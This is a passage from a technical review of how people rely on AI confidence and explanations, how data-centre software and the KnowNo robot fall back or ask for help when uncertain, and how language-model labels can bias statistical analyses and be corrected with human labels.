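When the AI wrongly labelled one cancer benign with 94% confidence, people's accuracy on it fell from 86% to 46%. The AI helped overall because it was usually right, but people using it were 67% accurate and would have reached 80% by following it every time.

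An explanation might help people tell good advice from bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The screen gave the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
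|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. They also gained far less than they could have, since someone who always copied an AI with 76% accuracy should get about 76% right.

The same researchers got a very different result with 80 people answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 60% of the questions right. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI itself. People shown explanations by human experts got 55.5%, and those shown probabilities for each option got 47.0%. A likely reason for the different result is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check.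 Even with the AI's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of its errors.

Source documents can make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two source documents next to the verdict. Participants chose to use 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words made no clear difference to these shares. Participants most often named the documents as the basis for their decisions, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

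### What people do with numbers

Behzad and colleagues used their income model to compare several displays in an experiment with 272 people. Participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. The model was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
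| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. This makes sense because overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject.

The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that its confidence was low for four and high for the other four. People who saw a confidence score were more likely to reject the low-confidence errors than people who saw only the prediction, but also more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Showing people the model's accuracy on similar cases had the same two effects.

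*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2025 study to recommend showing doctors how an AI performed on similar cases, and says this is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The study gives little support for the claim about confident errors. People who saw accuracy on similar cases followed these errors slightly less than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that a related approach, describing in words how an AI behaves on certain groups of cases, improved accuracy in some tasks but not others.

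People also respond to confidence scores that are unrelated to accuracy. Warren's team chose their claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants, who had no way of knowing this, used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low.

Even experts have trouble deciding which answer to trust when several AIs each give a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners built on older models. On one question, an AI gave the wrong answer with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer with 87%. The team rightly ignored the higher number and kept its own answer. When the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing by the AIs' confidence would have worked about as well as chance. Agreement could also mislead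 the teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong first answer and the other offered the right one, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't show whether they trust it at the right moments. Final accuracy alone doesn't show this either, because a person and an AI may have reached the same answer independently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that most now record a person's answer before and after the AI's advice. This allows two measurements:

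- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

In an invented example with 100 questions, the person and the AI are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. The AI alone is right on 30, and the person alone on 10. The table compares three displays, assuming that people always keep their answer when both are right and never find the right answer when both are wrong.

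| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning on doubtful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Keeps their own right answer | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 72% | 81% |

Both warnings cut the number of cases in which people give up a right answer for a wrong one from six to three. But the warning on every answer lowers trust across the board, so people also reject nine more pieces of good advice and end up worse off than with no warning. A researcher who counted only the first kind of error would rate the two warnings equally.

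These measurements require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which is known to reduce overreliance, so people may look more careful in the studies than they are with a chatbot that answers straight away. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work.

### Whether to show confidence

The puzzle experiment shows that it matters which answers carry a warning. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded exchanges in which an AI had chosen a piece they couldn't see. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added precise descriptions of the chosen pieces and expressed doubt about the choices they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of wrong choices and still accepted 74% of right ones.

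In a real system, the wrong choices aren't known in advance. When the researchers placed the expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, people followed the warnings but didn't make better decisions. That uncertainty was only slightly better than random at detecting errors, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and attaches warnings to 30 answers at random. On average, the warnings will cover 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones, so a reader who rejects every answer with a warning loses four right answers for each error avoided.

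The best argument for showing an AI's confidence is that it can raise accuracy above what either the person or the AI achieves alone. It did so in the income experiment, even though half of the AI's errors came with misleadingly high confidence. But the scores there helped identify which predictions to doubt, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which chatbot users rarely do. On the LSAT questions, seeing a probability for each option made participants no more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer.

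A developer should therefore first check how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions that users actually ask, and then test whether people who see it make better decisions. If the score fails either test, it is better to leave it out. When an answer is based on documents, showing the relevant passages is a good alternative because readers can check them, but the passages need to be on the same screen as the answer. In earlier studies that Warren's team cites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources.

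## Robots and data-centre software that hold back when in doubt

People who doubt a model's answer can look into it, but a system that relies on it often has to act at once. A data centre, for example, may need to reallocate processors every second. When a prediction is doubtful, the system can fall back on a simpler method or ask a person.

### Falling back in the data centre

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, tested fallbacks in three kinds of data-centre software. In each, an estimator measures how uncertain each prediction is as the system runs. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the prediction and uses the fallback. Retraining the model on newer data also helps, but usually only after bad predictions have done harm.

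The first task was to help Google's engineers design servers by predicting how much memory bandwidth a new server will use, meaning how fast data will move between its memory and its processors. The researchers trained six ordinary models on data from four types of server. The average error was between 6.6% and 8.5% on those types, but between 56% and 94% on a fifth type, Amber, which was not in the training data. The engineers need predictions for new types of server, so the low errors were a poor guide to how the models would do in practice.

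The researchers then built a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each internal connection instead of the single fixed number in an ordinary network. Each run draws new values from these ranges, so repeated runs give different predictions. The researchers used the mean of these predictions as the final prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The table shows the results after training on only two server types, Quartz and Topaz.

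| Server type | In the training data | Average error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz | Yes | 8.0% | 1.0 GB/s |
| Opal | No | 11.8% | 3.4 GB/s |
| Jade | No | 12.8% | 1.9 GB/s |
| Amber | No | 56.0% | 15.0 GB/s |

The uncertainty clearly separates Amber from Opal and Jade, the two new server types that the model predicts fairly well. A rule that rejected every new type would have discarded those useful predictions. But three new types are too few to show how often a bad prediction would come with low uncertainty.

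The uncertainty has the same unit as the prediction, so engineers can set the threshold by deciding how many gigabytes per second of error they can tolerate. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, they either drop the design or run a detailed simulation, which takes hours. The Bayesian network is also somewhat less accurate on familiar servers. When trained on all four types, it had an error of 8.7%, compared with 6.6% for the best ordinary model.

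The second task was managing a cluster of machines. An existing program called Sinan divides processors among the many small services that make up a web application. Every second, it predicts how slow the slowest responses would be under various allocations. In a test with a social network application, Sinan almost always met its performance target with 50 to 150 users, the range it was trained on. At 450 users, it missed the target more than 22% of the time. With more users, each request returned more posts, so it took longer than the model predicted.

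Gohil and colleagues assumed they could not change Sinan's model, so they built a check around it. The check looks up the model's errors on 3,850 past examples, gives more weight to those that resemble the current situation, and finds the margin that covers 90% of the errors by weight. This is a form of conformal prediction, which the next part explains. When the margin exceeds 15% of the predicted response time, or about 5 milliseconds, the system switches to a simple rule that adds processors when the existing ones are at least 60% busy and removes some when they are less than 40% busy. The rule runs at the same time as Sinan, so switching causes no delay.

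This reduced missed targets by 2–11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16%, but it would have meant replacing Sinan's model and needed far more memory and computing power. A more cautious version of the simple rule, used on its own, missed the fewest targets of all but allocated up to three times as many processors.

The third task was to direct requests to solid-state drives, which sometimes stall while they reorganise their data. A program called Heimdall predicts whether a drive will respond slowly and, if so, sends the request to a second drive. A typical request takes about 100 microseconds, so any check has to be much faster. The Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, and conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 past examples. With only 100 examples, conformal prediction marked 99.84% of requests as uncertain.

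The researchers instead measured how far each request's features were from the average of the training data, which took 7 microseconds. This distance has no unit an engineer could interpret, so the researchers set the threshold to include 90% of the training examples. The 10% farthest from the average would therefore count as uncertain even if the model were right about all of them.

As a fallback, the system sends the request to both drives and uses the first response. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, it did this for 5% of requests. The average response time fell by 12%, and the 99.9th percentile, which only one request in a thousand exceeds, fell by 56%. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, reduced these times by 18% and 57% but sent 17% of requests to both drives. The researchers preferred Euclidean distance because it needed far fewer duplicate requests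 and improved the slowest responses almost as much.

| | Server design | Processor allocation | Storage requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a prediction | Up to minutes | Milliseconds | Microseconds |
| Model can be replaced | Yes | No | No |
| Best estimator | Bayesian network | Conformal prediction | Distance from training data |
| Fallback | Simulation or dropping the design | Simple rule | Sending to both drives |

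No estimator was best everywhere because the most informative one was too slow for storage and required a new model for processor allocation. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain less often when the fallback takes more time or computing resources, so it should tolerate more uncertainty before running hours of simulation than before sending a duplicate request. The fallback can also be a better model instead of a simpler rule. *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, by Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues, describes switching from a fast decision tree to a more accurate neural network when uncertainty is high.

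All these systems use uncertainty as a stand-in for error, so a wrong prediction with low uncertainty still gets through.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model and needs only some examples with known answers that nobody used to train it. These are the calibration examples. For a model that chooses between several options, the steps are:

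1. Give each calibration example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Add 1 to the number of examples, multiply by the target and round up. With 99 examples and a 90% target, this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, score every option in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

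If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the method returns every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1, the method returns both bowls. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.92, the method would return only that bowl.

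The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Under this assumption, if we add the score of the new case's right option to the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right option.

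This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A bad model gives the right options low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. A 90% target also requires at least nine examples. With fewer, the method has to return every option.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average. If 80% of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the other 20% could contain it only 70% of the time and the average would still be 90%. Some researchers nevertheless describe the sets as "personalised" measures of uncertainty. Some methods guarantee the target for each of several groups chosen in advance, but they need more data. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee it for every individual case.

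The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because the new cases are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. Some versions of the method give more weight to relevant examples, which requires knowing how the data have changed. Others adjust the threshold after recent errors, which requires learning the right answers soon afterwards. In the Sinan test, the number of users grew far beyond the training range, so the 90% figure could no longer be relied on. The margin was still a useful warning sign, but the evidence for this is the fall in missed targets, not the mathematical guarantee.

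### A robot that asks

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In its system, KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's actions by writing four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses between the letters A to E, and the probability of each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The system scores letters instead of full sentences because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. If conformal prediction leaves one option, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several, the robot asks the person to choose.

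If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the right option is missing from the set, so a 90% guarantee for the sets also applies to the plans. The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets researchers might have collected, but a robot keeps reusing one calibration set. Ren and colleagues therefore collected 400 examples and calibrated for a stricter target, to be 99% sure of reaching the one they wanted. By their formula, a desired target of 85% means calibrating for about 89%.

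Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot faces next. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to any of the right actions. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.4. A threshold set from these scores covers all the steps together.

The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food by a person's tastes and handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold. They tuned the threshold so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

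| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

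KnowNo met its target for choosing plans and asked less often than the simpler method. But in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, well short of 85%, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The guarantee holds only if the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the action. Ren and colleagues hope to account for errors in vision and movement in the calibration.

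The robot also asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, which would leave a person little time for other work. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often. It would need more help with a worse model. When they tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever these were, KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it needed help with 86% of them.

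The experiments also assumed that people always give the right answer. The radiologists and doctors in earlier sections often followed wrong suggestions, so a person choosing from a robot's list may sometimes choose badly too. Such mistakes would lower the success rate below the guaranteed level.

### Giving prediction sets to people

A person can also use a prediction set to make their own decision. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), using a randomised trial with 450 people and then smaller experiments with another 150. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three options, and the third saw conformal sets. The two kinds of set contained the right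 answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were smaller on average and varied in size.

People given conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than people given three options. On the Reddit comments, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people given three options. With a less efficient method that produced larger sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets helped most when they contained a single option. They did not consistently make people faster, probably because reading a list takes time.

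However, the model's first choice was right on 67.2% of the Reddit comments, so participants would have done better by always copying it. The same was true of the Wikipedia names, and people with sets beat the model only on the photographs. The trial also can't show whether sets are better than other ways of presenting confidence, because the researchers hid the model's probabilities and its ranking of the options.

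The wording on the screen may also have misled people. They read, for example, that there was "a 92% probability" that the answer was one of three emotions. That figure is an average over all comments, and the true probability could be lower for a hard comment with a large set. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with large sets.

Hullman and colleagues make a more basic objection: nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a prediction set. A calibrated probability can go straight into a rule that weighs possible losses to choose an action. But a doctor can't tell from a set containing melanoma and psoriasis whether the two are equally likely or one is far more likely. In earlier studies, some people formed their own opinion first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others considered only the options in the set from the start.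 These habits can lead to different decisions from the same set.

The objection is weaker when people have too little time to consider every possibility, because a short list shows them where to look. But experts often know things that the model doesn't, such as what a patient has just said, and the guarantee doesn't account for that knowledge. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to find out how people use prediction sets before deciding what the sets should guarantee. They don't conclude that people should avoid prediction sets.

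### Prediction sets for cautious programs

Designers can specify exactly how a program uses the prediction set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies decision makers who care less about their average result than about the minimum result they can count on with, say, 90% probability. If they know only the prediction set, their best rule is to find each action's worst outcome across the options in the set and choose the action whose worst outcome is best.

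Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two routes, and the numbers show how good each result would be.

| | Corridor clear | Corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0 |
| Long route | 7 | 7 |

If the corridor is blocked 20% of the time, the short route is better on average, scoring 8 compared with 7 for the long route. But if the robot must achieve its result with 90% probability, it should take the long route, because the short one fails too often. The rule leads to the same choice when the set contains both "clear" and "blocked", because the worst outcome is 0 for the short route and 7 for the long one. If the set contains only "clear", the robot takes the short route.

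The rule of Kiyani and colleagues also accounts for the stakes. A program that follows it can act without asking if one action is good enough for every option in the set, whereas a robot using KnowNo asks for help whenever several options remain, even if the difference between them hardly matters.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a cautious decision maker loses nothing by reducing a model's probabilities to a set, if the set is designed for the decision at hand. Their method chooses the sets using the probabilities and the value of each result. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave better results than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

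The guarantee is still an average, so the method puts more of the permitted errors on cases where caution would greatly reduce performance. If the robot takes each route half the time and the long route never goes wrong, the short route can fail 20% of the time without breaking a 90% guarantee. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses guarantees that apply to each action separately.

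The guarantee also puts no limit on how bad the remaining 10% of results can be. This may be acceptable if a blocked corridor only delays a delivery, but not if the robot could injure someone. The designers could raise the target to 99.9%, but with fewer than 999 calibration examples, the method would always list every option.

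## Language-model labels fed into statistical analysis

Social scientists often have to label thousands of texts before they can analyse them, for example by marking which online comments are hostile. Many now use a language model to do this. The labels then go into a regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome differs between groups or changes with other variables. The regression is a dependent component, but unlike the data-centre software in the previous section, it has no uncertainty threshold or fallback and treats every label as correct.

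### A false difference from labels that are 90% accurate

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to find hostile reader comments at two newspapers. The researcher samples 1,000 comments from each, and 30% of each sample is hostile. Hostile comments at the first paper tend to be ironic, so the model misses some of them. Readers of the second often quote insults to complain about them, and the model marks some of these comments as hostile.

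| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments | 300 | 300 |
| Hostile comments the model misses | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless comments the model marks | 0 | 100 |
| Comments the model marks | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The regression estimates a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 24, when the true difference is zero. Collecting more comments would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

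Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. If the model marks a share *s* of hostile comments and a share *w* of harmless ones, it marks *s* × *p* + *w* × (1 − *p*) of a group in which a share *p* is hostile. Subtracting one group from the other gives

(*s* − *w*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

With *s* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, but a difference of zero stays zero.

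When a model labels two groups of equal size with 95% accuracy, its errors can change the measured difference between them by at most 10 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a real difference of 5. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias, but that is too strong for this kind of comparison.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the odds of a side effect by a factor of 2.7. They then estimated this factor from the labels of three imaginary annotators.

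| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| Mostly missed side effects in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Mostly missed side effects in the comparison group | 93.8% | 4.2 |

On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, the least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. The two more accurate annotators were further off, in opposite directions.

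Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open models. In a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American schoolchildren, every model's essay scores confirmed that the lessons helped. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores, and the model that agreed best with the human graders didn't give the largest effect. In a study of Russian state television, the human labels showed that news coverage linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite. The human labels in that study came from crowdworkers and may contain errors too, but the models contradict each other, so they can't all be right.

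### Testing 2,361 hypotheses twice

Baumann and colleagues published a much larger test in September 2025. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

Each of the 2,361 hypotheses compared two groups of texts, for example on whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, then ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. If the two conclusions differed, they counted the one based on the model's labels as wrong.

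| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1B (smallest model) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none (Type I error) | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show (Type II) | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction (Type S) | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is half the sum of the three rows above it. It leaves out Type M errors, where the analysis reaches the right conclusion about a difference but gets its size wrong. Even when the conclusion was right, estimates based on GPT-4o's labels were off by about 40% on average.

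"Difference" here means a statistically significant one. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same. When a result is near this threshold, changing a few labels can change whether it is significant. Suppose people mark 150 of 500 texts in one group and 124 of 500 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.065, so the difference is not significant. If the model marks two fewer texts in the second group, the p-value drops to 0.047, producing a false positive, or Type I error. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the risk of a Type I error was close to 70%.

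Some of the 31% therefore reflects tiny changes that moved a result across the significance threshold, where the result from human labels is hardly more certain than the one from the model's labels. But error rates also stayed high for results far from the threshold, so even a very low p-value doesn't guarantee that a result is correct.

### Why accuracy and prompts predicted so little

Baumann and colleagues looked for features that predicted a wrong conclusion, but all the features together explained only 15% of the variation. More than half of that came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, and another fifth came from the task. Label accuracy, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation, or about 1% of the total.

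The newspaper example suggests why. A false difference depends on how errors are spread between the groups, which accuracy doesn't measure. At 90% accuracy, the false difference could be anywhere from zero to 20 points. In one task, a model was 93% accurate but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than if the same level of error had been spread randomly across the texts.

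The style of the prompt mattered even less. Adding worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained part, and adding more detail accounted for 0.01%. A good prompt may be worth more than these figures suggest, because it can also raise accuracy, which the analysis counted separately.

Switching between prompts and models could change a conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports the most striking result can therefore easily reach a false conclusion, even without meaning to cheat. Choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results prevents this kind of selection, but the chosen combination can still give a wrong answer.

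### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full test with the models of 2026. In the closest study, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The study varied whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

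Repeating the same setup produced nearly the same labels, but changing the setup produced different ones. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and setup. On average, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech, while the older GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8%. For the estimated share of offensive language in 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, but it grew to 12.8 points when it included uncertainty from the choice of model and setup.

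Confidence scores didn't reveal the problem. They were better at predicting whether a model would repeat its own label than whether people would agree with it, and asking for the scores changed the labels. But these findings concern overall shares, and a shift of the same size in every group would not change the differences between groups.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models label too leniently while others lean towards neutral labels, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse a finding without changing the analysis.

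Errors can also enter a statistical analysis when a model writes the code that prepares the data. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), data prepared by Gemma 4 31B gave exactly the right answer in all six regressions. With data from the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, an income difference of −£38.64 became +£10.60. Its scripts ran without a warning, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the data with the correct version cell by cell.

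### Correcting an average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's labels for many texts with human labels for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a simple identity. Every human label equals the model's label plus the difference between them, so the same is true of the averages:

average human label = average model label + average of (human − model)

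The researcher knows the model's average for all the texts and estimates the model's average error from a random sample that people have labelled. The correction works however bad the model is, because the sample measures that error directly, much as a few dozen known structures were used to recalibrate AlphaFold's scores.

Suppose the model marks 30% of 10,000 texts. People then label another 500 texts from the same source. Of those 500, the model also marks 30%, people mark 24%, and the two disagree on 10%.

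| | People mark it | People don't mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks it | 110 | 40 |
| Model doesn't mark it | 10 | 340 |

The difference (human − model) is −1 for 40 texts, +1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, so it averages −30/500, or −6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

The margin of error has two sources, the limited number of human labels and the limited number of texts:

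1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Together, these variances give a margin of 2.9 points. With the hand labels alone, the variance is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1824 / 500), or 3.7 points.

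| | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Hand labels alone | 24% | 3.7 points |
| Hand labels and model, corrected | 24% | 2.9 points |

The estimate from the model's labels alone looks the most precise, but it is the only one that is wrong. With the correction, 500 hand labels give about as much precision as 850 would without it. The correction helps because the differences between the model's labels and the human labels vary less than the human labels themselves, which requires a reasonably good model. If people and the model disagreed on 18% of texts instead of 10%, with the same averages, the corrected estimate would have a slightly wider margin of error than the estimate from hand labels alone.

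A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this risk by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, which can fall to zero if the model is useless. In the example, people marked 73% of the texts that the model marked and 3% of the others. That 70-point difference corresponds to a weight of 0.7, which reduces the margin of error to about 2.5 points.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians have used the formulas behind prediction-powered inference (PPI) since the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who developed PPI, had acknowledged the connection for averages, but their method also covers medians, regressions and other quantities.

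### Correcting a comparison between groups

A correction for the overall average can fail completely when the aim is to compare groups. In the newspaper example, the share of comments the model marks is 10 percentage points too low at one newspaper and 10 too high at the other. The average error across both is zero, so a single pooled correction would leave the false 20-point difference unchanged. Mozer proves that more human labels don't reduce this kind of bias.

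Correcting each group separately solves this. If people label another 250 random comments from each paper, the corrected difference should be around zero, with a margin of 6.6 points. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to plan a human-labelled sample that covers every group they want to compare, and to decide in advance how much agreement with people is good enough.

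Design-based supervised learning builds the correction into each text's label. The researcher chooses texts for human labelling at random with known probabilities, which may differ between texts. A second model then learns from these texts to predict the human label, using the language model's label and whatever else is known about the text. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the formula for the corrected label:

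prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being chosen

For texts that nobody has labelled, the corrected label is the prediction. Suppose a harmless comment, whose true label is 0, has a predicted value of 0.30 and a 5% chance of being selected for people to label. If it is selected, its corrected label is 0.30 + (0 − 0.30) / 0.05 = −5.7. This single value is far from the true label, but in 20 possible draws, on average 19 would give 0.30 and one would give −5.7, and the mean of these is 0. A regression on the corrected labels is therefore right on average, whichever groups it compares.

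### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that has people label the texts on which the model is most likely to be wrong. The second method reduced false positives to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and the first also reduced them considerably. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than a simple mixture of human and model labels did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%.

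Part of this loss comes from reporting uncertainty accurately. In the newspaper example, with a margin of 6.6 points, a real difference of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because they produce more significant results overall, including false ones.

This doesn't explain why human labels alone did better. In theory, a correction that can give the model's labels zero weight should do about as well as human labels alone, but choosing the weight or training the second model on a small sample probably adds error. Results also vary between datasets. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that on one misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not find the reason.

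One improvement is to keep the model's probabilities. A hard label turns 0.51 and 0.99 into the same 1, although people are more likely to agree with the label when the probability is 0.99. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares probabilities and hard labels as regression inputs, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of the regression results for Claude Sonnet 5 on two of the paper's three datasets.

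| | Hate speech, hard labels | Hate speech, probabilities | Protests, hard labels | Protests, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.51 | 5.16 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.67 | 4.84 | 5.34 | 4.38 |
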